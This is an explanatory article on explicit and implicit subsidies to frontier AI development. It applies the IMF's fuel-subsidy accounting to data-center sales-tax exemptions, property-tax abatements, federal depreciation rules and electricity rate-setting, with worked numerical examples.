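# Subsidies and unpriced costs of frontier AI development

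## What is the difference between an explicit and an implicit subsidy?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do this work in data centers, buildings full of specialized computers that run day and night. They pay for the chips, staff and electricity, but other people bear some of the remaining costs. A state may waive sales tax on the computers, a utility may spread the cost of a new power line over all its customers, and people who live near a gas plant breathe its exhaust. Public money paid for part of the research behind the models. If a model contributes to a disaster, the damage could exceed the value of everything its developer owns.

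Most people would call the tax waiver a subsidy. Polluted air is harder to classify because somebody bears a cost but no government makes a payment. Economists who study coal, oil and gas have argued about this for over a decade, and their debate has produced two terms. An explicit subsidy is the part of the cost of supplying something that a government or other payers cover instead of the buyer. An implicit subsidy is the portion of costs to third parties that the price leaves out.

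### How the IMF measures a fuel subsidy

The best-known estimates come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The newest edition, *Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), compares fuel prices in 170 countries with an "efficient price", the price a buyer would pay if it covered every cost of the fuel.

The calculation starts with the supply cost, which covers the labor, capital and raw materials used to produce and deliver the fuel. If the country could have exported the fuel for more than that, the calculation uses the export revenue instead. A government that sells its own oil at home below the export price is therefore subsidizing it, even if the state oil company covers its costs.

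Next comes the external cost. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who were not party to a transaction and that the price does not reflect. For fuels, Black and colleagues count climate damage, deaths from air pollution and, for road fuels, congestion, accidents and wear on the roads. Two gaps then follow:

> efficient price = supply cost + external cost
>
> explicit subsidy per unit = supply cost − price paid (zero if the price covers the supply cost)
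>
> implicit subsidy per unit = efficient price − the higher of price paid and supply cost (zero if the price already covers everything)

Multiplying each gap by the quantity sold in a year gives a yearly total. The Fund also adds the general consumption tax for fuel that households buy, but not for fuel that businesses use as an input. An AI developer renting computers is likewise a business buying an input.

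In this example with invented numbers, an hour of time on an AI chip costs $2.00 to supply and does 50 cents of harm to outsiders, so the efficient price is $2.50. Tax breaks and cheap power take 30 cents off the supply cost, so the developer pays $1.70. The 30-cent discount is the explicit subsidy, and the 50 cents of unpriced harm is the implicit subsidy. The table shows how these subsidies change if the government replaces the discount with a 20-cent levy, and if the discount stays but a new study finds the harm to be ten times as large.

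| Case | Price paid | Supply cost | External cost | Explicit subsidy | Implicit subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted computing | $1.70 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| Levy replaces the discount | $2.20 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.00 | $0.30 |
| Discount stays, study revalues the harm | $1.70 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $0.30 | $5.00 |

Over a billion hours, the new study raises the estimated implicit subsidy from $500 million to $5 billion. The explicit subsidy is still $300 million, and no budgets have changed.

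### Why valuation dominates the total

Black and colleagues put explicit fossil fuel subsidies at $725 billion worldwide in 2024, or 0.6 percent of world GDP, and implicit subsidies at $6.7 trillion, or 5.8 percent. Nine-tenths of the total therefore depends on how the IMF's economists value harm. Air pollution makes up 39 percent of the total and climate change 32 percent.

The climate part uses $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide. This is roughly the carbon price that, according to economic models, would hold global warming to 2°C at the lowest cost, not an estimate of damage. The obvious alternative is the social cost of carbon, which is the present value of the damage from one more tonne, with future losses discounted at a chosen yearly rate. Black and colleagues cite a recent estimate of about $185, but call such estimates contentious because they vary widely with the discount rate and the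 treatment of climate tipping points. The world emitted 37 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2024, so switching from $85 to $185 would add about $3.7 trillion, raising the whole total by about half.

For air pollution, the equivalent choice is the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US policy uses a value of about that size. The Fund's economists assume $7.8 million for the United States, $5.4 million for Japan, and less for poorer countries. India and Vietnam have relatively dirty coal plants and many people exposed to the smoke, while Japan and the United States have made considerable progress in cutting emission rates. Yet because of the assumed values of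 a life, estimated pollution damage is only $3 to $6 per gigajoule of coal in India and Vietnam, compared with $6 to $8 in Japan and the United States.

The IMF's estimate of global fossil fuel subsidies rose from $1.9 trillion in a 2013 report to $5.3 trillion in a 2015 paper. *The IMF and Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, a chapter on the history of the Fund's definition, attributes the increase to a higher valuation of externalities, especially air pollution.

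The implicit figure is still not arbitrary, because its dollar values are based on physical estimates of how much soot a plant emits, how many people inhale it, and how much their risk of heart disease rises. It is much more certain that the world underprices fuel than by how much. Black and colleagues report that their general finding of underpricing would broadly hold, though less definitively, even if climate damage were left out entirely.

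### Is an unpriced harm a subsidy at all?

Many people with differing politics deny that implicit subsidies are really subsidies. The Carbon Tax Center, which campaigns for a heavy carbon tax, accepts the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) damage estimates in *The real fossil fuel subsidy is the absence of carbon pricing*, but objects that unpriced damages are not giveaways from taxpayers. Tice (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight on U.S. Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, a brief that criticizes climate policy, splits the IMF's US figure for 2022 into $3 billion explicit and $754 billion implicit, and denies that the implicit part is a government subsidy of any kind. Tice adds that the implicit part is more than twice the GDP of the US oil and gas industry. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the IMF's figure also covers coal and traffic congestion, and a product can do more harm than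 it earns.

Trade law supports the objectors. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy exists only where a government makes a financial contribution, or supports prices or incomes, and someone benefits. Uncollected revenue counts if it was "otherwise due", but a pollution tax that no legislature has enacted is not due. Even the IMF warns on its *Fossil Fuel Subsidies* dataset page that it uses the word differently from macroeconomic statistics. Governments have also mostly avoided counting unpriced harm as a subsidy. According to *The IMF and Fossil Fuel Subsidies*, the G20's peer reviews left it out of their definitions, the UK Treasury disagreed with the IMF, and Danish officials found the IMF's definition too far-reaching.

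The practical complaint about the word "subsidy" is that it misleads people about how much money is available. Black, Parry and Vernon-Lin (2023), in *Fossil Fuel Subsidies Surged to Record $7 Trillion*, put the combined total of explicit and implicit subsidies in the headline, and newspapers repeated it as though governments had paid it out. Our World in Data's *How much in subsidies do fossil fuels receive?* (2025) points out that there is no $7 trillion to spend on something else. Taxing the harm would not raise the full amount either. Black and colleagues project total subsidies at 7.2 percent of world GDP in 2035, but calculate that raising every fuel to its efficient price would bring in only 3.3 percent, because people would burn less fuel and so pay less tax.

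The Fund's economists use the term "implicit subsidy" for convenience and say that readers who dislike it may speak of underpriced environmental or external costs instead. But they consider environmental costs as real as supply costs, though more uncertain. *Not all fossil fuel subsidies are created equal* defends the term itself, arguing that the public does bear these costs, in lost lives and livelihoods.

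The dispute over whether to call unpriced pollution a subsidy reflects an older one about who owns the air. The economist Arthur Pigou held that whoever causes a harm should bear its cost. A Pigouvian tax does this by charging an amount equal to the damage that one more unit of the activity does to others. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the polluter need not bear the cost, and that society could divide up rights to pollute and let people trade them. Calling free pollution a subsidy takes Pigou's side, because it assumes that the public already held the right to clean air and gave some of it away. If a factory already held the right to pollute, nobody gave it anything, although its smoke does the same damage.

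So "implicit subsidy" and "underpriced external cost" can refer to the same quantity, and we learn little about AI from which label is used. The distinction between explicit and implicit subsidies does matter, because the remedies differ. A government can end an explicit subsidy by no longer paying it, but to end an implicit one it has to impose something new, such as a tax, a rule or a liability.

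### Tax breaks need a benchmark

Published totals differ even for explicit subsidies, which should be easier to measure. Tice gives three global figures for 2022, with $474 billion from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), $1.2 trillion from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and $1.3 trillion from the IMF. For 2023, Black and colleagues at the IMF cite $0.62 trillion from the IEA and $1.1 trillion from the OECD, making the OECD figure the larger of the two. Tice and the IMF economists probably use different OECD series.

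The disagreement comes partly from different methods. The IMF and the IEA compare prices with supply costs, while the OECD adds up what it finds in budgets and tax codes, including tax expenditures. A tax expenditure is revenue that a government forgoes because a provision departs from the benchmark, the normal tax that would otherwise apply. Black and colleagues warn that such estimates are highly sensitive to the assumed benchmark.

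In a hypothetical case, a state charges 6 percent sales tax but exempts servers, and a developer buys $1 billion worth. The tax expenditure is $60 million. The next year, the state cuts its sales tax to 4 percent for everybody, so the tax expenditure on the same purchase is $40 million. The subsidy has shrunk by a third, even though the developer paid no sales tax in either year. If the analyst thinks a normal sales tax should never fall on business equipment, the subsidy was zero in both years.

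The benchmark problem is minor for fuels, because producer subsidies, which include tax breaks for drilling and mining, make up only 10 to 15 percent of the IMF's explicit total. Tax provisions matter much more for AI developers, who buy equipment and buildings, so the benchmark problem does too.

Timing complicates tax breaks further. Tice describes the US rule that lets oil companies deduct certain drilling costs immediately rather than over several years. The Treasury loses revenue now and gets it back later, when no deductions remain. After drilling collapsed in the mid-2010s, the rule brought in net revenue for a while. The subsidy in a deferral is the difference in present value between paying the tax now and paying it later. If a company puts off a $21 million tax bill for five years and the discount rate is 5 percent, the later payment is worth $21 million ÷ 1.05⁵, or about $16.5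 million, today. The subsidy is therefore roughly $4.5 million, and counting the full $21 million would overstate it by a factor of nearly five.

### Rules for counting

Applying the method to AI first requires separating transfers from real losses. A $60 million tax break costs the state $60 million and gives the developer the same amount, so society as a whole is poorer only by the cost of any distortions the break causes. When exhaust shortens someone's life, nobody receives what that person loses. Adding the two into a single total would hide how much of it was redistribution and how much was a loss to society.

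People most often get this distinction wrong with electricity prices. A pecuniary externality affects others only through market prices, so one group's loss is another's gain. If data centers bid up the price of power from existing plants, households lose what the plants' owners gain. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists rising electricity and water prices among AI's externalities, and part of that rise is presumably pecuniary. But the paper also describes utilities that build for demand that never arrives and then, with a regulator's approval, recover the cost from residents. Those residents are covering the gap between what the data center pays and what serving it costs, which fits the definition of an explicit subsidy. An analyst has to separate these parts of a higher bill before classifying any of it.

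Yearly and one-off amounts also need separate treatment, because pollution damage recurs every year while a grant for a new building is paid once. Converting the grant into equal yearly payments makes the two comparable. At a 5 percent discount rate, $1 billion today is worth about $80 million a year for 20 years.

When two industries contribute to the same harm, its cost can be counted twice. The IMF's economists attribute pollution from power plants to the coal or gas they burn and assign electricity itself an environmental cost of zero. The $6.7 trillion therefore already includes the cost of pollution from generating a data center's power. An analyst can attribute that cost to the fuel or to the data center, but not to both. Faivre and Cen similarly argue that a charge on AI's environmental harm should cover only what existing taxes miss.

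Finally, only part of a data center's effects should be attributed to frontier AI. Data centers also store photographs, stream films and process payments, and much of the AI they run is not frontier AI. If frontier work uses a fifth of a data center's electricity, about a fifth of the exhaust should be attributed to it. These uses are hard to separate in practice. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used for searches counts as AI-related when the searches also produce data for training models. No formula answers that, so anyone making an estimate has to state the share they assumed.

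### Where the method fits AI badly

The IMF developed this method for fuels. Each liter of diesel burned in the same kind of truck does about the same damage, but an hour of computing has no standard harm. Even for fuels, some costs are only loosely tied to the amount used. A higher gasoline tax leads some people to drive less and others to buy a more efficient or electric car, but those who switch cars still add to congestion. Black and colleagues estimate that only 32 percent of the long-run saving in gasoline comes from less driving, and they scale down the congestion and accident costs in the efficient price accordingly. A charge on computing would need a similar correction for every harm that is only loosely tied to the amount of computing.

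Rare, very large losses are harder to price than pollution. The usual method is to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster gives an expected loss of $10 billion a year, while a 1-in-100,000 chance gives $100 million. Pollution estimates rest on death records and emission measurements, but there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes to show which probability is more accurate. Faivre and Cen describe the inputs as inherently speculative.

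Then there are benefits nobody pays for. Pigou's reasoning runs in both directions: if research helps people who never bought it, it deserves support equal to that benefit. The IMF's fuel accounts contain external costs only. They also set any negative gap to zero, so an overtaxed fuel never offsets an undertaxed one. For gasoline the omission of benefits does little harm, since the driver who burns it gets most of the good of it. For AI the same habit would tilt the result toward finding a subsidy. The formula needs another term:

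> efficient price = supply cost + external cost − external benefit

Suppose each hour of computing in the first row of the invented example also produces 60 cents' worth of knowledge that others use for free. The efficient price then drops from $2.50 to $1.90, and the developer paying $1.70 underpays by 20 cents instead of 80. The subtraction should not include the benefits that paying customers get from a model, because they are party to the transaction.

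## Which tax breaks do data centers get, and are they subsidies?

The most expensive tax breaks that American states give data centers are sales tax exemptions. A data center company is the end user of the servers it buys, so it would normally owe sales tax on them, at 6 percent in Loudoun County, Virginia, but most states waive it. The exemptions typically cover building materials, servers and racks, cabling, backup generators, batteries, cooling systems and fire protection, according to *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* by LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025). Both work for Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that wants states to cancel the exemptions.

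A company usually has to apply for a tax break and promise a minimum investment and number of jobs. *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* (Walczak, 2026), a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, lists the terms in the largest markets. Virginia requires $150 million in investment and 50 jobs, with lower thresholds in distressed areas. Texas requires at least $200 million and 20 jobs, and its exemption lasts 10 to 20 years, depending on the project's size. Minnesota collects the tax on equipment and refunds it later.

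Legislators wrote most of these thresholds when data centers were far smaller, so nearly every new one qualifies. LeRoy and Tarczynska found no state that capped what a company could save or what the state could lose in a year. Servers wear out or go out of date within about five years, and Virginia, like many states, exempts the replacements too, so the savings recur. Some states also waive tax on electricity. Texas still does, but Minnesota ended that part of its exemption in July 2025.

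### What the exemptions cost

States have been very bad at predicting the cost.

| State | Early forecast | Later figure | What the later figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $327 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion (revised forecast, same year) | State and local tax, two programs |
| Virginia | $2.8 million for fiscal 2012 | $1.94 billion in fiscal 2025 | State and local tax |
| Texas | $130 million for fiscal 2025 | $1.0 billion (revised forecast, same year) | Two programs, including tax on electricity |
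| Ohio | $136 million for fiscal 2025 | Nearly $1.6 billion in 2025 | State tax only |

Georgia's forecast went wrong fastest, with its budget office raising the estimated cost of its data center sales tax breaks more than sevenfold in eight months, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026). The state auditor's much lower figure of $474 million covers only state tax under one program in the previous fiscal year.

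The Virginia comparison is the least fair, though it looks the most dramatic. Cardinal News (2026) reports that the official estimate covered the first investment in a single project and listed the cost in later years as unknown. The Commonwealth Institute starts from a slightly different early figure, $2.1 million, and calculates that the cost has grown 900-fold. Most of that growth comes from the arrival of an industry that the estimate was not meant to predict. A better test is the forecast that accompanied the exemption's 2016 renewal, which put the cost for fiscal 2021 at $56.6 million. LeRoy and Tarczynska report that the state later put the cost for fiscal 2022 at $81 million, then changed its method and raised that figure to $411 million.

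The current Virginia figure, $1.94 billion, is based on what companies reported. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) adds up what 56 operators claimed on $33.2 billion of exempt purchases, and notes that nobody independently validated the claims. The total is at least plausible, since it is 5.9 percent of those purchases, close to the ordinary tax rate.

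Ohio officials projected the cost of the exemption from past claims, which were a poor guide because the industry was growing so fast. Fortune (2026) reports that the exemption cost $554 million in 2024 and then nearly tripled. Signal Ohio reports that local governments lost another $166.8 million from their own sales taxes in 2024. Those governments had little say, because a state that certifies a data center usually waives the local share of the tax along with its own.

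The four later figures add up to about $7 billion a year. That sum mixes forecasts with reported losses and covers every kind of data center, so only part of it applies to frontier AI. Nobody can produce a reliable national total. States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) describes an April 2026 study by Good Jobs First, which found that 14 states don't disclose their losses: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah. In some of them, no agency collects the data. Indiana's analysts said in 2024 that so few companies had claimed the exemption that a total would reveal confidential tax information. Good Jobs First believes that most of the 14 states are violating a public accounting standard that requires governments to disclose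 tax abatements.

### Local property tax

Cities and counties also reduce property tax on data centers. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a representative three-building complex in metropolitan Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion including equipment. The complex would owe $33.6 million a year in property tax at average local rates, but local governments waive $5.9 million of that, or about 18 percent.

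Property-tax abatements are easier to call a subsidy than the sales-tax exemption, because other owners of commercial property in the same county pay the ordinary rate. Their total is also harder to calculate. LeRoy and Tarczynska found eight state programs that include property-tax abatements, of which only three disclose any data on the losses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that critics accuse Fulton County officials of assessing data centers below their true value, which would also cut the tax bill, but without anyone having voted for an abatement.

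Many localities collect substantial revenue from data centers even after abatements. Walczak cites Loudoun County, where data centers produce almost 45 percent of county revenue on 3 percent of the land. An executive at Equinix, a data center operator, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the exemptions only move tax from the state's sales tax to the county's property tax. That is partly right, but the property tax can offset the exemption only for centers that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because the rest would have owed the property tax anyway.

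### Is an exemption just the normal treatment?

Walczak denies that the sales-tax exemptions are subsidies. He argues that a sales tax should fall on final consumption. If a state also taxes the machines businesses use to make things, the tax adds to prices at every stage of production, and consumers pay sales tax on a price that already includes it, which economists call pyramiding. Grocery chains and cereal makers both use data centers to track their stock, so taxing servers would raise food prices even in states that choose not to tax groceries. Taxing inputs also gives companies a reason to build in another state, whereas a tax on final sales applies equally to local and out-of-state sellers.

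American states mostly follow this principle for factories. Of the 45 states with a sales tax, Walczak counts 41 that exempt manufacturing machinery automatically, without requiring promises about jobs or investment. Only New York and West Virginia do the same for all data centers. By his count, 39 of the 45 treat data centers worse than factories. Few people object to the roughly $11.5 billion a year in tax that Texas waives on property used in manufacturing, which is over ten times what it waives for data centers.

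Tax practice abroad also supports his view. Most other rich countries have a value-added tax, which falls only on the value each business adds, so a company gets back the tax it paid on its servers. The IMF's fuel accounts treat business inputs the same way. By that benchmark, the sales-tax subsidy to data centers is zero.

The weak point of this argument is that it compares data centers to factories. LeRoy and Tarczynska measure the exemption against the tax that an end user of equipment would normally pay, and many businesses do pay it. Walczak accepts that every state taxes some business inputs. The clearest comparison is between data centers. In Virginia, a company whose own servers fall below the $150 million threshold pays tax on the same machines that Amazon buys tax-free. In Texas, a data center that rents space to many tenants also pays, because only single-tenant buildings qualify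 for the exemption. Whatever an ideal sales tax would look like, these rules give large operators an advantage, worth about 6 percent of a server's price, over smaller rivals. Walczak would remove that advantage by exempting everybody, but it remains until a state does so.

Critics also point out that many of the services data centers sell are not subject to sales tax, so exempting the inputs as well leaves some consumption untaxed at every stage. Walczak replies that most of these services are inputs to other businesses. He estimates that free services supported by advertising make up roughly 15 percent of output, though he admits the figure is imprecise. Taxing the final service would make more sense than taxing the server, but a state that does neither gets no sales tax revenue from that consumption.

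Walczak's claim that the tax would be ruinous is less convincing. He cites a model in which a data center costing $1 billion makes a profit of $33 million a year, and tax on replacement servers takes 29 percent of it. But a profit of 3.3 percent on investment is very low. If the same center made $150 million, the same tax would take about 6 percent.

A fair account of the exemptions uses both benchmarks. Virginia's exemption is an explicit subsidy of about $1.9 billion a year when compared with the tax other computer buyers owe by law, but it is not a subsidy when compared with an ideal consumption tax.

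### Would companies have built the centers anyway?

Another dispute is whether the exemptions pay for themselves. If a company builds in Virginia only because of the exemption, the state loses no sales tax that it would otherwise have collected, and it gains income and property taxes. If the company would have built there anyway, the state loses the sales tax and gains nothing in return. Evaluators therefore try to estimate what share of construction would not have happened "but for" the exemption.

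The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the Virginia legislature's audit office, estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data center investment receiving the exemption would not have come to the state without it. JLARC judged the exemption relatively effective but warned that it had too little information to estimate the full effect on the budget. The Virginia Department of Taxation still uses the 90 percent estimate and notes that a more recent JLARC analysis put the share as high as 100 percent. On that basis, the department calculates that the state and its localities gain a net $1.25 billion from two years of investment.

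With the exemption, Virginia expects to collect $5.35 billion in other taxes over about five years and give up $3.23 billion in sales tax, which leaves $2.11 billion. Its revenue without the exemption depends on how many companies would still come. If all of them did, they would pay both the sales tax and the other taxes, for a total of $8.58 billion. The report assumes that only a tenth would come, which yields $0.86 billion.

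> gain from the exemption = $2.11 billion − (share that would have come anyway × $8.58 billion)

The gain disappears once about a quarter of the investment would have come without the tax break. It therefore depends on this share, which JLARC estimated before the AI boom.

Georgia has since produced a much lower estimate. Its 2022 evaluation adopted Virginia's 90 percent figure because too few companies had used the new exemption to supply local data. For the next evaluation, Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, used state records on 34 data centers and a database of centers in all 50 states to build a statistical model that accounts for competing exemptions in neighboring states. They concluded that the exemption was responsible for 30 percent of data center construction and that the rest would have happened without it. If the share were also 30 percent in Virginia,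 the $1.25 billion gain there would become a $3.9 billion loss.

Justice and Shepherd's companion study of Minnesota (2025, in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*) found that the share due to the exemption fell from 50 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2024. They suggest that exemptions become less effective as neighboring states copy them. The two studies share a team and a method, so they don't independently confirm each other, but they use much more data than the Virginia estimate they replaced.

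A 30 percent effect is too small for Georgia to recover the revenue it gives up. Justice and Shepherd estimate that the state gave up $474.2 million in fiscal 2025 and got back $41.5 million from the extra activity, a net loss of $432.6 million. They expect the loss to reach $780 million in 2030, compared with the $57 million that the 2022 evaluation projected for that year.

Their net figure somewhat overstates the loss to the budget, though. If 30 percent of the centers would not exist without the exemption, the state could never have taxed their servers. Excluding the tax on those servers leaves $332 million in lost revenue and a still large net loss of about $290 million.

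The 30 percent figure also matters for jobs. GPB (2026) reports that the state auditor's first summary credited data centers with 28,350 construction jobs, and that a correction three weeks later cut this to 8,505. The new figure is exactly 30 percent of the old one, so the first summary had evidently credited the exemption with all of the industry's construction jobs.

The Georgia study also offers some support for the exemption. It estimates that each dollar of forgone revenue generates $2.86 of extra economic activity in the state between 2018 and 2030, compared with $1.32 if the state had collected the dollar and spent it on public services. Minnesota's exemption generated less, 98 cents compared with $1.19, because building there slowed while the refunds continued. These figures measure economic activity rather than state revenue, and much of the money spent on a data center immediately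 leaves the state to pay for servers made elsewhere. The tax Ohio waived in 2024 and 2025 implies about $37 billion of exempt purchases at the state's 5.75 percent rate. Governor Mike DeWine gives the same figure for all data center investment in those two years, which suggests that nearly all of it went to equipment.

All these studies are about which state a center went to. When Georgia wins a project from Tennessee, the country gains little, and both states may have given up revenue in the contest. Even if the 90 percent estimate is right for Virginia, American AI companies would not necessarily have built 90 percent fewer data centers without tax breaks.

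### What states reversed in 2026

Twenty-eight of the 38 states with data center incentives considered cutting or ending them in 2026, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). Far fewer did so, and some of the reversals are more limited than they sound.

**Ohio** has paused new awards but has not repealed the exemption. Governor DeWine had earlier vetoed a repeal, Bloomberg Government reports. In 2026 he told the state's tax credit authority to stop considering new requests after a meeting on June 1. *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the freeze was still in force in late November and that a wider bill to regulate the industry had died. Another bill, which would end new awards from October 2027, had just had its first committee hearing. The freeze does not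 affect Amazon, Meta and Google, three of the biggest builders in the state, because their older agreements cover any facility they build in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, respectively.

**Arizona** also has a temporary moratorium on new exemptions, according to Walczak. In **Illinois**, Governor JB Pritzker proposed a two-year pause on new awards starting in July 2026. Walczak's table describes the law in June, when the exemption was still open to qualifying projects, so it doesn't show whether the pause took effect.

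**Virginia** kept its tax exemption for data centers and added a tax on the electricity they use. State senators wanted to end the exemption early, members of the House of Delegates wanted to keep it until 2035 as promised, and the dispute left the state without a budget when the regular session ended. Under the compromise, data center operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2028. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls the tax the first of its kind and reports that collections are capped at $600 million a year.

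A center drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would owe about $9.6 million a year. At the cap, the tax would recover less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025. Unlike the tax it partly replaces, it charges old centers as well as new ones and rewards efficient chips. It is a poor pollution tax, however, because operators owe the same tax on nuclear power as on gas power. An analyst could subtract the revenue from the tax break or from the cost of the unpriced pollution, but should not subtract it from both.

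### Income tax paid later is worth less than it looks

The federal government has no sales tax to waive, but it has made servers much cheaper to buy in the short run. The 2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act lets any business deduct the full price of new equipment in its first year of use, rather than over several years as the equipment ages. The law also restored the immediate deduction of spending on research done in the United States, including software development. Since 2022, companies had had to spread that deduction over five years.

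Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of servers and pays the federal rate of 21 percent. Deducting everything at once saves $210 million in tax this year. Deducting $200 million a year for five years, starting now, saves $42 million each year, which also comes to $210 million. The only difference is the timing, and at a 5 percent discount rate the yearly savings have a present value of

> $42 million × (1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴) ≈ $191 million

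The immediate write-off is therefore worth about $19 million to the company, although it lowers the first-year tax bill by $168 million. At a 10 percent discount rate, the benefit would be about $35 million. If servers lose their value in three years, as Walczak suggests for the most advanced centers, the write-off should be compared with a three-year schedule, and the benefit at a 5 percent discount rate falls to $10 million.

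A widely quoted estimate by the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, is that four companies avoided about $51 billion in federal income tax. The institute's usual method is to multiply a company's US profits by 21 percent and subtract the tax currently due, which counts postponed tax in full. If the entire $51 billion were tax postponed through deductions for five-year equipment like the servers above, the postponement would be worth only about $6 billion in present value. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the $51 billion is tax that the companies will never have to pay, such as the amounts covered by research credits. Some of it is also a one-time effect of the 2025 law, which let companies deduct any research spending from the three previous years that they had not yet deducted.

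A company that buys more servers every year can keep postponing tax, because the deductions on its new servers outweigh the ones it has already used up on older servers. The postponed tax, in effect an interest-free loan from the government, then keeps growing, and the treasury collects less each year than it otherwise would. But the benefit on each order of servers is still a few percent of the price.

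Whether an immediate write-off counts as a subsidy also depends on the benchmark. Supporters of taxing consumption rather than income regard it as the normal treatment of any investment. But many of them would also end the deduction for interest, which the United States still allows within limits. A company that borrows to buy servers can write off the whole price and also deduct the interest on the loan, which can push the tax on a marginal investment below zero. AI developers share this advantage with every other business that buys equipment on credit.

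A credit is much more generous than a deduction because it cuts the tax bill directly. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35 percent credit for building chip factories to AI data centers, makers of AI servers and parts for the power grid. OpenAI argued that this would lower the cost of capital and attract private investment. If the credit covered servers, the three kinds of tax break for the same $1 billion order would compare as follows.

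| Tax break | Headline saving in the first year | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Sales-tax exemption at 6 percent | $60 million | $47 million |
| Immediate write-off instead of five years | $168 million | $19 million |
| 35 percent credit | $350 million | $277 million |

The exemption is worth less than $60 million because the company could have deducted the sales tax from its federal taxable income. About $13 million of the revenue the state gives up therefore goes to the US Treasury. The credit is worth less than $350 million because the company can't deduct the part of the price that the credit covers. Even so, OpenAI's proposal would be worth over ten times as much per server as the write-off all businesses already get.

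### Tax holidays abroad

Countries that refund value-added tax to businesses cannot attract data centers by exempting them from it, so they tend to offer relief from tax on profits. Thailand exempts approved data centers from corporate income tax for up to eight years. In its February 2026 budget, India offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers worldwide from Indian data centers.

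These offers can cost less than their length suggests. A data center that makes no profit gains nothing from a profit-tax holiday, whereas a sales-tax exemption saves it money as soon as it buys servers. A company based in the United States may also owe American tax on some of the profit that India leaves untaxed. And if the company would otherwise have served its foreign customers from Singapore, India gives up very little, because it would not have taxed those profits anyway.

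## How can a power contract shift costs to other customers?

Data centers can also get a discount on electricity, and a utility's other customers may end up paying for it. A center that draws 400 megawatts around the clock saves about $35 million a year for each cent taken off the price of a kilowatt-hour. Large customers are cheaper to serve, so a low price is an explicit subsidy only when it falls below the cost of serving the center. That cost depends on how regulators do the accounts.

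### How a utility recovers its costs

Most Americans get their electricity through a private utility with a legal monopoly on delivery in its territory, so a state commission decides what the utility may charge. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) describes the calculation. The commission starts with the rate base, the value of the utility's power plants, lines and other equipment after depreciation. It multiplies the rate base by an allowed return, which pays lenders and shareholders, and adds the year's expenses, such as fuel, maintenance, taxes and depreciation.

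> revenue the utility may collect = rate base × allowed return + yearly expenses

Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026) puts the return for shareholders at about 9.7 percent. Lenders accept less, so the combined return is lower. A utility earns this return on a new power line but not on fuel, so it has a reason to prefer the solution that requires the most construction. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson made this criticism in 1962.

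The commission then divides the total among customer classes, such as households, shops and factories, according to what each class costs to serve. Households usually pay the most per kilowatt-hour because they need a large network of local wires, while a factory takes its power from a high-voltage line. But all classes use the same power plants, and no formula for splitting a shared cost is objectively right. Martin and Peskoe (2025) point out in *Extracting Profits from the Public*, a Harvard Law School paper, that once the commission has fixed the total, one class can pay less only if another pays more.

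### When a new customer lowers bills, and when it raises them

Suppose a utility has a rate base of $10 billion, an allowed return of 7 percent and expenses of $1.3 billion. It is therefore allowed to collect $2 billion a year. If it sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, customers pay an average of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 400-megawatt data center then signs a contract at 8 cents. If it runs constantly, it will use 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year and pay $280 million. The table gives the first-year accounts for three versions of this example, assuming new equipment lasts 40 years.

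| | Spare power plants | New plant needed | New plant, half the expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investment | $400 million | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Return at 7 percent | $28 million | $140 million | $140 million |
| Depreciation | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Fuel and other running costs | $140 million | $140 million | $70 million |
| Cost of serving the center | $178 million | $330 million | $260 million |
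| What the center pays | $280 million | $280 million | $140 million |
| Other customers' bills | 5.1 percent lower | 2.5 percent higher | 6 percent higher |

If the utility has power plants to spare, it only has to build some power lines. The data center pays $102 million more than it adds to costs, and everybody else's bills can fall. If the utility has to build a plant, the same contract costs the other customers $50 million a year. If the center then uses only half the power it ordered, the other customers lose $120 million.

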